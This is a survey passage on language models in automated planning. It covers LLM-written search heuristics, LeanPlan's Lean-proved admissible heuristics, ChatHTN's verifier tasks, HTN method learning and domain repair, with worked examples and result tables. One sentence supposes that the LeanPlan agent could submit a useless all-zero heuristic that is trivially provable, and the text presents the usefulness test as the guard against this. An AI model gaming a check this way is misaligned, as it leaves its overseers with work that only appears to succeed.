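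The Spanner heuristic assigns each loose nut the nearest unassigned spanner and adds a large penalty for any nut left without one. The gain comes from steering the search away from states in which the worker has walked past a spanner it needed. FF can't detect this problem because it relies on the delete relaxation.

### Repair with counterexamples

Trying 25 heuristics on 99 problems each takes a lot of computing, and the model can't tell from a coverage score what went wrong. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) gave the model a more precise target, a heuristic good enough for hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Hill climbing reaches the goal if every non-goal state it can reach has a successor with a lower estimate, and no move to such a successor leads into a dead end. They call a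 heuristic with this property "direct".

A checker searches the training problems for violations and stops at the first one. The model then receives the state where it occurred, along with the heuristic's estimates for that state and all its successors, and writes a new heuristic.

In Blocksworld, one early heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the arm held a block, and added two if the held block's destination was blocked. Suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and blocks 1 and 3 have to swap places. Two blocks are misplaced, so the estimate is 4. Picking up block 3 raises the estimate to $4 - 1 + 2 = 5$, because block 1 still covers block 2. Picking up block 1 also gives 5, so hill climbing is stuck at the start. The final heuristic adds the two extra actions as soon as two blocks are in each other's way, so the estimate is 6 at the start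 and falls to 5 after either move.

The next table gives the number of problems solved, out of a total of 900 across ten domains, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the generated heuristics, and the figure for direct heuristics is an average over three runs.

| Heuristic | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 | 573 | 430 |
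| Direct | not tested | 623 |

The method needed 3.4 heuristics per domain on average instead of 25, and checking them took about 11 minutes instead of 206 hours of processor time. Although the check covered only small training problems, hill climbing reached a state without a better successor only once in 2,700 attempts on test problems, and all the other failures were timeouts. Even in Sokoban it never got stuck this way, but it solved only 30 of the 90 problems there, presumably because computing the estimates was too slow on the large ones.

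### One heuristic for all domains

All of these programs work in a single domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) wanted a heuristic that, like FF, works on any PDDL problem, so that a new domain requires no further model calls. Their system evolves C++ code inside the Scorpion planner. In each of 320 steps, one of three models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 or MiMo-v2.5-pro) rewrites an existing heuristic. If the code crashes or doesn't compile, a model gets up to four chances to repair it. The heuristic then guides a greedy search on 100 training problems from ten domains. A quarter of its score depends on how many problems it solves and the rest on how fast it solves them.

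The archive of heuristics is a four-by-four grid. One axis measures how many states the search evaluates compared with FF, and the other how many it evaluates per second. A new heuristic is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a precise, slow heuristic doesn't replace a rough, fast one. The system keeps three such grids and copies the best heuristics between them every ten steps.

A run cost about $16 when the models answered without reasoning, $24 with low reasoning effort and $33 with medium effort. More reasoning produced more code that worked, but the working heuristics were no better. Runs that started from the blind heuristic, which gives almost no guidance, did better on the whole than runs that started from FF.

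The test ran the same greedy search with every heuristic on 720 problems from eight other domains. The best evolved heuristic solved 368, while the two strongest of 19 human-designed heuristics, $h_{\text{add}}$ and FF, solved 352 and 350. Although its run started blind, the evolved heuristic is a version of FF, which the models evidently reproduced from their training data. It adds penalties to the length of the relaxed plan, one for each variable the plan changes more than once and another for each unmet goal. In the parcel problem, the relaxed plan has three actions. It changes the parcel's location twice, which adds two points because that location is part of the goal, and the unmet goal adds three. The estimate is 8, while the true cost is 4. The overestimate does not harm a greedy search, which uses only the order of the estimates.

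The lead of 16 problems is probably somewhat inflated, because Gestrin and Seipp ran the evolution 18 times and chose which heuristics to highlight by their results on the test problems. They tested each heuristic alone in a plain greedy search. LAMA and other strong planners combine several heuristics with other techniques, so the experiment doesn't show that the evolved heuristic would improve them.

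### Optimal plans from evolved patterns

None of the heuristics so far is admissible, so A* could return a suboptimal plan. Testing can't guarantee admissibility, because a heuristic that never overestimates on a thousand small problems may overestimate on a larger one.

Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, avoid the difficulty by having the model write a Python program that chooses patterns, rather than the estimate itself. A pattern is a small set of atoms, and the planner solves the version of the problem that contains only those atoms. Any plan for the full problem also works in the smaller version, so the optimal cost of the smaller version can't exceed that of the full problem. A bad choice of patterns makes the estimates low and the search slow, but it can't make the estimates too high. Saturated cost partitioning,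 the method that Scorpion uses, then adds the estimates without counting any cost twice.

For the delivery domain, a good program would return the abstractions from the earlier Scorpion example, with one pattern for each parcel and the truck. Similarly, one pattern from the evolved program for Childsnack follows a single sandwich from the kitchen to a child, and others group everything at one delivery place.

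Kimi K2.5 wrote the programs over 100 rounds of evolution per domain. The test had 30 problems in each of seven domains. The strongest baseline used every useful pattern of up to three atoms.

| Domain | Evolved patterns | All small patterns | Random atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Floortile | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
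| Satellite | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Transport | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| All | 61 | 75 | 41 |

The random version kept the goal atoms in each evolved pattern and replaced the rest, so its lower total shows that the model's choice of the other atoms was better than random. Systematic patterns gave better estimates in most cases, but there were so many more of them that each state took longer to evaluate. On the 40 problems that every method solved, the systematic method produced 49,157 patterns and the evolved programs produced 1,230. The evolved patterns failed badly in Miconic, the lift domain. Phung and colleagues explain that small patterns already capture nearly everything that matters there, so larger ones add little.

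### A heuristic with a proof

Patterns are only one way to build an admissible heuristic. LeanPlan, which Pereira and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets the model write any heuristic but requires it to prove that the heuristic never overestimates. The heuristic and the proof are both written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

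An ordinary program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a heuristic, a list of assumptions about the problems it applies to, and a proof that it is admissible. The proof must show that the heuristic is zero at every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost, which together imply admissibility (see the earlier section on heuristics). The agent runs the planner on the training problems and revises the heuristic until it can't improve it further.

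A separate program then rebuilds everything and rejects any proof that adds an axiom or uses a command that skips steps. It also requires the heuristic to solve at least as many training problems as Scorpion and to explore fewer states on the problems both solve. Without this test, the agent could submit a heuristic that returns zero for every state, which is easy to prove admissible but useless. On average, the process took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain.

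The heuristic for Miconic is short enough to follow by hand. Let $W$ be the set of passengers still waiting, $R$ the set riding in the lift, and $F$ the set of floors where someone has to get in or out, leaving out the floor where the lift is now. The estimate is

$$h(s) = 2|W| + |R| + |F|.$$

A waiting passenger still has to get in and out, a riding passenger only has to get out, and the lift has to visit every floor in $F$ at least once. The lift can go from any floor to any other in one move.

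Suppose the lift is at floor 1, Anna is waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and Ben is waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 2. At the start, $W$ contains both people, $R$ is empty and $F = \{2, 3\}$, so $h = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6$.

| Action | $W$ | $R$ | $F$ | $h$ | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Anna, Ben | | 2, 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Lift goes to floor 2 | Anna, Ben | | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Anna gets in | Ben | Anna | 3 | 4 | 5 |
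| Lift goes to floor 3 | Ben | Anna | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Anna gets out | Ben | | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben gets in | | Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift goes to floor 2 | | Ben | | 1 | 1 |
| Ben gets out | | | | 0 | 0 |

The estimate starts one too low because $F$ counts floor 2 once, but the lift has to go there twice. The third action corrects this. The lift reaches floor 3 but leaves floor 2, where Ben still has to get out, so floor 3 drops out of $F$ and floor 2 enters.

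No action can lower the estimate by more than one. A move reaches one floor, so it removes at most one floor from $F$. When a passenger gets in, $2|W|$ falls by two and $|R|$ rises by one. When a passenger gets out, $|R|$ falls by one. Neither action changes $F$, because the lift stays where it is and $F$ already leaves out that floor. The Lean proof also has to show that the PDDL actions change the three sets in this way, which requires assumptions that PDDL doesn't enforce, such as that each passenger starts on at most one floor.

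### LeanPlan against Scorpion

Both planners had five minutes for each of the 90 problems in each domain. Every action has a cost of one, so the lowest-cost plan is also the shortest.

| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
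| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| **Ten IPC domains** | **221** | **281** |
| Orrery (new) | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns (new) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (new) | 7 | 22 |
| **Three new domains** | **51** | **67** |

More than two thirds of LeanPlan's lead on the competition domains comes from Spanner. Its heuristic there compares the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners that the worker has or can still reach, and rejects a state if there are too few spanners. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191. Its advantage was greatest on problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain, where it solved 53 of 595 and Scorpion solved 13.

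The new domains involve aligning the wheels of a clockwork model of the solar system, moving water between tanks, and moving data around a quantum chip. They were not public before the experiment, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't have remembered heuristics for them. The five-minute limit is shorter than usual, and the researchers cut Scorpion's preparation time to fit it. The agent ran only once on each domain, so a second run might give noticeably different heuristics.

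### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies only to problems that satisfy the agent's assumptions. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any problem that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test problems, all in Cisterns, and Scorpion solved one of the three. Rejecting these problems is sensible, since LeanPlan might otherwise return a suboptimal plan.

LeanPlan can't prove that a problem has no solution. Its heuristics should give an infinite estimate to any state from which the goal can't be reached, but they return whole numbers, so LeanPlan uses $2^{40}$, about a trillion, for infinity. In principle, a state with that estimate could still have a plan whose cost is above $2^{40}$. If the search runs out of states, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found no plan.

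LeanPlan also covers only plain STRIPS with actions of equal cost, so a dispatcher could use it to find the plan with the fewest actions but not the shortest route in kilometres. Its proof applies only to the PDDL file, which may describe the depot incorrectly. Given the faulty `drive` action, which leaves the truck in two places at once, LeanPlan would return the wrong three-step plan and a proof that no plan valid under that file is shorter.

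### Should a model plan or build planners?

In June 2026, Seipp gave a talk at the ICAPS workshop titled *LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners*. He grants that the latest models beat the strongest classical planners in several domains, but argues that a planner component written by a model is "faster, cheaper, and far less energy-hungry" to use than the model itself and keeps guarantees such as optimality. Seipp co-authored five of the studies in this section, so most of the evidence for his argument comes from his own group.

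The evidence for having a model write the heuristic is strong when there are many problems to solve in the same domain. By a rough calculation for DeepSeek R1, a batch of 25 heuristics, which cost 77 cents, pays for itself after 30 to 60 problems. In a study by Corrêa and colleagues of how well models plan by themselves, R1 wrote plans for 360 problems, each in a standard and a disguised version, for about $9. That is one to three cents per problem, depending on whether the $9 covers both versions. For a single problem, asking for the plan is cheaper. Gestrin and Seipp also recommend using a model as the planner for one-off tasks "where formal guarantees are less critical".

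The argument also assumes that a correct domain description and a set of training problems exist, and a company with an unusual warehouse may have neither. LeanPlan used 20 to 99 training problems per domain.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) replaces the PDDL description with a Rust program that lists the possible next states and tests for the goal. A language model reads the program and writes a heuristic, usually for one specific problem, so it usually has to write a new one for each problem. On 360 numeric problems from the 2023 competition, search with heuristics written by GPT-4.1 solved up to 247, while the best single planner solved 217. A combination of six heuristics, chosen for their results on the same problems, solved 295. The method also worked on a Pac-Man game that would be hard to write in PDDL, but a person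 had to write the Rust program for it.

In some domains, such as Sokoban, generated domain-specific heuristics have also brought no clear gain over human-designed ones. DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 30 of the 90 Sokoban problems, compared with 31 for FF in the same planner. The direct heuristics solved 30, compared with 29 for FF, and LeanPlan solved 30, compared with 31 for Scorpion. It is also unclear how much the newer methods still depend on familiar names. LeanPlan's new domains rule out memorised heuristics, but their PDDL files still contain meaningful words such as "siphon" and "twist". Phung and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with disguised names.

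## How have language models been combined with hierarchical planning?

An HTN planner can only plan tasks that its methods describe, and those methods take a long time to write. Language models are trained on large amounts of text about how people do things, including recipes, repair manuals and company procedures. A model that can explain how to deliver a parcel should be able to write the `deliver` method, or at least break the task into subtasks when that method is missing.

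Researchers have done far less work combining language models with hierarchical planning than with PDDL. The 2025 HPlan workshop on hierarchical planning at ICAPS received only five submissions. One obstacle is that no benchmark pairs English descriptions with correct HTN methods. Another is that HDDL dates only from 2020, so the models' training data probably contains much less of it than of PDDL.

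Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*, listed how researchers had used language models with PDDL and found that hardly anyone had tried them with HTNs. They also tested how well Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an ordinary model from 2024, plans without help on problems from 15 domains of the 2023 competition's total-order track. The model had to write both a plan and the decomposition that leads to it.

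| Result | Problems (of 534) |
|---|---|
| Plan in the right format | 190 |
| Plan that works | 25 |
| Decomposition in the right format | 16 |
| Correct decomposition | 0 |

Of the 25 working plans, 18 were in Freecell, a card game. The working plans and the correctly formatted decompositions were mostly for different problems. PandaDealer, which won the competition, averaged about 0.75 out of 1 in the same domains on a score that also rewards low-cost plans. The roadmap's result is a weak guide to current reasoning models, which can write much longer PDDL plans than this model could.

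### Subtasks in plain English

Many language-model agents also break a large task into smaller ones, but in prose. A typical agent prompts the model for a list of subtasks, then prompts it to split each one further until the steps seem small enough. For the parcel, the list might be "drive to B, collect the parcel, return to A, hand it over".

This list of steps looks like the `deliver` method, but it has no preconditions, and its steps don't refer to actions whose effects a program knows, so a planner can't work out whether the third step is possible after the second. If the list leaves out the last step, the mistake has no effect until the truck is back at A with the parcel still on board. *LODGE* (2025), a paper on robot planning, points out that splitting a task also creates dependencies between its parts. SHOP2 handles these dependencies by tracking the state after every action, whereas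 an agent with a list in English has only the model's judgement to rely on.

### ChatHTN: asking when the methods run out

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) uses ordinary methods where it can and turns to a language model only when these fail. It follows SHOP's procedure, but each compound task has stated preconditions and effects, as in HTN-MAKER. Whenever ChatHTN replaces a task with a method's subtasks, it adds a "verifier task" after them. If no method leads to a plan, it asks ChatGPT to break the task into actions and adds these to the task list, again followed by a verifier task. If this also fails, that branch of the search fails.

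ChatHTN therefore calls the model not only when it has no applicable method but also when every applicable method has failed.

Each request to ChatGPT takes two prompts. The first contains the actions as Python functions, the task with its preconditions and effects, and the current state, and asks for a step-by-step breakdown of the task. The second asks ChatGPT to turn its answer into a bare list of the given actions. The researchers found that two smaller prompts worked better than one large one.

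A verifier task is an action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the effects of the task just completed. In the case that SHOP2 could not solve, the parcel starts in the truck at A and has to be delivered to A. No method applies, so ChatHTN queries ChatGPT. The correct answer is the single action `unload parcel1 truck1 a`, after which the parcel is at A and the verifier task succeeds. If ChatGPT instead answers with a drive to B, the truck can make the drive, but the verifier task fails because the parcel is still in the truck, and ChatHTN rejects the answer.

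### What ChatHTN guarantees

ChatHTN's plans are sound because it checks both actions and compound tasks. It adds an action to the plan only if the action's preconditions hold in the current state, so the whole plan can be carried out. It moves past a compound task only if the verifier task succeeds, so the task's effects hold when it ends. Both checks are ordinary computation and do not depend on whether ChatGPT was right.

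Muñoz-Avila and colleagues expected to need verifier tasks only for ChatGPT's answers, but they had to add them after hand-written methods too. Methods that had always worked together sometimes produced wrong plans when ChatGPT had handled one of the other tasks, presumably because its actions left the world in a state the methods were not written to handle.

This kind of soundness is weaker than the usual one for HTN planning because it covers only the effects that someone has specified. For the mechanic's test drive to B and back, the only specified effect on the truck's position is that it ends at A, where it started. If the test-drive method were missing, ChatHTN would accept any sequence of actions that leaves the truck at A, even if the truck never moves.

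ChatHTN is also incomplete. Like SHOP, it can get stuck in endless loops, and ChatGPT's answers created more of them. The implementation therefore records which tasks it has tried in which states and abandons any branch that repeats a task in the same state. ChatGPT is not guaranteed to find a decomposition even when one exists.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: logistics, a household robot, and a drone that searches for survivors. They removed methods one at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time. They gave ChatHTN up to five attempts at each test because ChatGPT, here GPT-4-turbo, gives different answers to the same question.

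With all methods in place, ChatHTN solved every problem without calling ChatGPT. It also found a plan in all of the roughly 40 tests with methods missing, succeeding at the first attempt in all but five. Some of these tests needed no call because the missing method covered only a special case, such as a task that is already done. The hardest methods to replace were at the top of the hierarchy. Without the method for moving a package between cities, ChatHTN needed all five attempts, since ChatGPT had to write the plan for the whole journey. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed actions, but ChatHTN rejected them all.

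These tests illustrate the soundness result but can't show how often ChatHTN would succeed in general, because they cover only one problem per domain and allow repeated attempts.

### Learning from the model's answers

ChatHTN does not store ChatGPT's answers after using them, so if five parcels need the same missing method, it may query ChatGPT five times. Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended ChatHTN to turn every successful answer into a new method.

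The difficult part is working out when the new method applies, and they do this by goal regression, which works backwards from the task's effects. If $g_i$ is the set of facts that must hold after action $a_i$, then the facts that must hold before it are

$$g_{i-1} = (g_i \setminus \mathrm{add}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a_i).$$

Suppose ChatGPT is asked to deliver a parcel from B to A and answers with the usual four steps. The calculation starts with the last step.

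| Action | Facts that must hold before it |
|---|---|
| `unload parcel1 truck1 a` | `in parcel1 truck1`, `truck-at truck1 a` |
| `drive truck1 b a` | `in parcel1 truck1`, `truck-at truck1 b` |
| `load parcel1 truck1 b` | `parcel-at parcel1 b`, `truck-at truck1 b` |
| `drive truck1 a b` | `parcel-at parcel1 b`, `truck-at truck1 a` |

The last row gives the preconditions of the new method. The program then replaces every object with a variable, so the method works for any parcel, truck and pair of depots. However, A was both the truck's starting point and the parcel's destination, so the same variable replaces both, and the method applies only when the truck starts at the destination. For a truck at a third depot, the planner would have to query ChatGPT again and learn a second method.

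The system also gives every task a "termination method", which does nothing if the task's effects already hold. This would fix a flaw in the hand-written `deliver` method, which made the truck load a parcel that was already at its destination and unload it again.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila ran experiments on logistics problems with five packages and rescue problems with five survivors. They used ten random problems per domain, removed one method at a time and ran each case three times. Learning consistently reduced the number of calls to GPT-4-turbo. They show the savings in bar charts but don't state an overall figure. In the best case, if the method for rescuing one survivor is missing, a single call can replace five. They deleted the learned methods after every problem, so a planner that kept them would presumably need even fewer calls.

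Learning often raised the success rate too, because fewer calls to ChatGPT meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time and its answers were independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row would be $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$.

The learned methods are flat lists of actions, so the system can't learn recursion. For example, a method learned from a place with two survivors works only for two, so a place with three requires another call to ChatGPT. HTN-MAKER's methods, in contrast, can refer to one another. Learning also helped little when a top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write a plan for the whole problem. In logistics, these plans often had more than 50 actions.

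Both systems assume that the list of actions is complete. Smith and MacLellan (2025), in *L.E.A.R.N*, also let the language model propose new actions, which their system then checks and organises within an HTN. This is riskier because a program can test whether a sequence of known actions works, but it can't check from the domain file whether a new action describes the real world correctly.

### Writing a whole HTN domain

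Puerta-Merino and colleagues later built L2HP, a software library for writing HTN models with language models, described in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*. The language model fills in a template from an English description, and a program then converts the template into PDDL or HDDL files and passes them to a planner. The researchers tested both formats on 2,270 PlanBench problems, but with only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old.

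| Result | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| The program could read the template | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| The files had valid syntax | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

Only 17 of the 2,270 HDDL models led to a plan, and the researchers didn't check whether these plans were correct. Many failures had more to do with format than with planning. In HDDL mode, the program could read none of the 600 templates for ordinary Blocksworld but 423 of the 600 for Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under different names. The language model also had only one attempt and received no error messages.

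PlanBench is an awkward test of hierarchical planning, as Puerta-Merino and colleagues acknowledge. Its descriptions include actions and goals but not procedures, so the model had to invent the tasks and methods and turn each goal into a task. The resulting hierarchies were often shallow.

Newer models do much better on syntax. In *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models* (2026), La, Mahadevan and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro write HDDL domains for Blocksworld and for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. All 144 Blocksworld domains and 141 of the 144 Overcooked domains were usable enough to test. This task was easier than the one in the L2HP study because the models received a correct PDDL domain and had to add only the tasks and methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired syntax errors using messages from two HDDL parsers.

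### Learning from video

La and colleagues mainly asked whether a model can learn methods by watching somebody do the task. They showed the models frames from recordings of a Blocksworld simulation and of people playing Overcooked. Some prompts also included a list of tasks to write methods for, and some had no images. They then gave each finished domain to the PANDA planner, with 60 seconds per problem.

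The Blocksworld domains did well, and on average they did better without images. The models had probably learned the domain in training, so the recordings mostly added distraction. In Overcooked, 63 of the 141 domains didn't solve any problems. In 30 of these, at least one action that the game requires did not appear in any method. The action most often missing was putting an item on a table, which is how one cook passes it to the other.

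Images helped most where the cooks had to cooperate. On the hardest Overcooked problems, the domains written without images solved none, and neither did those based on a recording in which the players worked separately. Some of the domains based on recordings of cooperation solved a few. A list of tasks also helped a lot on the easy and medium Overcooked problems. Claude did best in Blocksworld, where it wrote the most methods, and Gemini did best in Overcooked, where it wrote the fewest.

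La and colleagues counted a problem as solved if PANDA returned any plan. The actions came from the given PDDL domain, so the plan could be carried out, but a badly written method could still leave part of the task undone. A verifier task like ChatHTN's would catch some of these cases.

*E-UHTP* (Giacomuzzo, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) generates HTNs for robots that assemble products alongside people, using annotated video demonstrations.

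### Repairing methods as grammar

A language model can try to fill in a few steps missing from an existing set of methods. *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* (Lutalo and Bercher, 2026) starts from a faulty domain and one plan that ought to be possible. The task is to insert as few actions as possible into the methods so that they can produce this plan. These insertions can't change whether the plan is executable, so preconditions and effects can be ignored. The domain can then be treated as a context-free grammar in which each method is a rule for rewriting a symbol.

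Suppose the `deliver` method has lost its last step, the unloading. If 1 stands for the drive to B, 2 for the loading, 3 for the drive back and 4 for the unloading, the model sees something like this:

```
A1 -> A2 2 A3
A2 -> 1
A3 -> 3
Target: 1 2 3 4
```

A1 is the delivery, and A2 and A3 are the two `get-to` tasks. The grammar can produce only 1 2 3 with these rules. Adding 4 to the end of the first rule repairs the grammar.

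First, an ordinary program removes rules that can't contribute to the target, for instance because they would make the plan too long. The language model then proposes insertions. It sees only numbers and labels, so it can't rely on familiar names. Finally, a parser checks whether the repaired grammar produces the target.

The test used 156 domains from the 2020 competition, from which other researchers had randomly deleted actions. The earlier method translates the repair into an HTN planning problem and runs a planner on it. The time limit was 20 minutes.

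| Method | Repaired (of 156) |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140 |
| Earlier method, any repair | 76 |
| Earlier method, fewest insertions | 57 |

The two versions of the earlier method either finished quickly or ran out of time. The language models used far more computing power, so the hardware wasn't equal. Lutalo and Bercher could compare o4-mini's repairs with the known minimum in 57 cases, and 42 matched it. The model failed more often on plans of more than about 40 steps. In two of its 11 failures, it made changes that the instructions ruled out, and in the other nine, its repairs didn't produce the target plan.

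This is one of the strongest results for language models in hierarchical planning, and the disguised names make it more convincing. But a successful repair may not restore the original method. In the example, adding 4 to the third rule also produces the target with a single insertion, so the parser accepts that repair too. The truck would then unload the parcel as part of driving to A, and `get-to` would be wrong wherever else the domain uses it. Lutalo and Bercher suggest using several valid and invalid plans to narrow the choice. Their method handles only missing actions, not missing methods or steps in the wrong order.

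### Heuristics for HTN search

The language model can also write a heuristic for choosing between existing methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues did this by adapting the procedure that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had used for PDDL domains, in which a model writes a batch of heuristics in Python and a test selects one. An HTN heuristic must account for the remaining tasks as well as the state.

The researchers tested nine models on 180 problems from seven total-order domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The prompt for generating heuristics contained the HDDL domain, its smallest and largest problems, and a worked example from another domain. For each model and domain, they chose the heuristic that led the planner to explore the fewest states on the smallest problem. The generated heuristics ran in Pytrich, an HTN planner written in Python.

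They compared the results with two existing heuristics in Pytrich. TDG assumes that the planner will use the lowest-cost method for every remaining task, and LMCo counts the landmarks that the plan still has to reach. They also ran PANDA in four configurations, which solved between 134 and 153 problems. The table shows the best configuration, which uses the FF heuristic.

| Domain | Problems | PANDA (FF) | TDG | LMCo | Generated, chosen in advance | Generated, best afterwards |
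|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 29 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Depots | 30 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 30 |
| Robot | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Rover | 30 | 26 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers | 20 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Lamps | 30 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| **All** | **180** | **153** | **132** | **130** | **143** | **155** |

The last column counts a problem as solved if a heuristic from any of the five main models solved it with any of three search algorithms. This isn't achievable in practice because it requires knowing the results beforehand. With similar hindsight, picking PANDA's best configuration for each domain would solve 157 problems. The column "chosen in advance" is more realistic because it fixes one model and one search algorithm per domain, but it still uses that model's best heuristic for each problem. By that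 measure, the generated heuristics solve more problems than either existing heuristic in the same planner, but ten fewer than PANDA.

The gain over TDG comes from using the current state. TDG always assumes that the truck is already in the right place, which is the shortest case of `get-to`. It therefore counts only the loading and unloading, plus a small amount for each method, and estimates the parcel delivery at 2 actions. A heuristic that uses the truck's actual location can give the correct estimate of 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic of this kind for Depots, where hoists and trucks move stacked crates. It adds nothing for a crate that is already in place, 3 actions for one in a truck, 5 for one at another depot, and 4 more for each crate on top. With this heuristic, the planner solved all 30 problems.

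### Where the generated heuristics fail

In Robot, PANDA solved all 20 problems, while Pytrich solved at most 11 with any heuristic, generated or not. The gap is therefore probably due to the planner rather than the heuristics. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so there are no choices for a heuristic to guide.

Of the 928 heuristics that the models wrote, 365 failed a basic loading test, mostly because the code expected an input at the wrong point. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 wrote 20 heuristics for each of six domains, and only those for Towers passed. Another 81 of the 928 loaded but solved no problems, most often because they treated the state as a list, although Pytrich stores it as one large number. Meneguzzi and colleagues did not correct the prompt after seeing the results, because that would have amounted to tuning it on the test problems. Their main experiment gave the models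 no error messages, and a repair step like the one Gestrin and Seipp used would probably have fixed many of these mistakes.

Some heuristics ran without errors but gave no guidance. One that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for Depots looked up a property that doesn't exist in Pytrich, so it returned zero for every state. In all, searches with 44 Depots heuristics from three models explored the same number of states and solved the same 17 problems. The selection test couldn't detect this failure, because even an unguided search solves the smallest problem.

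A bad heuristic only slows Pytrich down, because the planner never discards a state because of a heuristic estimate. The experiment covered only domains where all tasks have a fixed order. When tasks can interleave, as in the two deliveries that share one trip, a heuristic would also have to indicate which task to continue next, which Meneguzzi and colleagues leave for later work.
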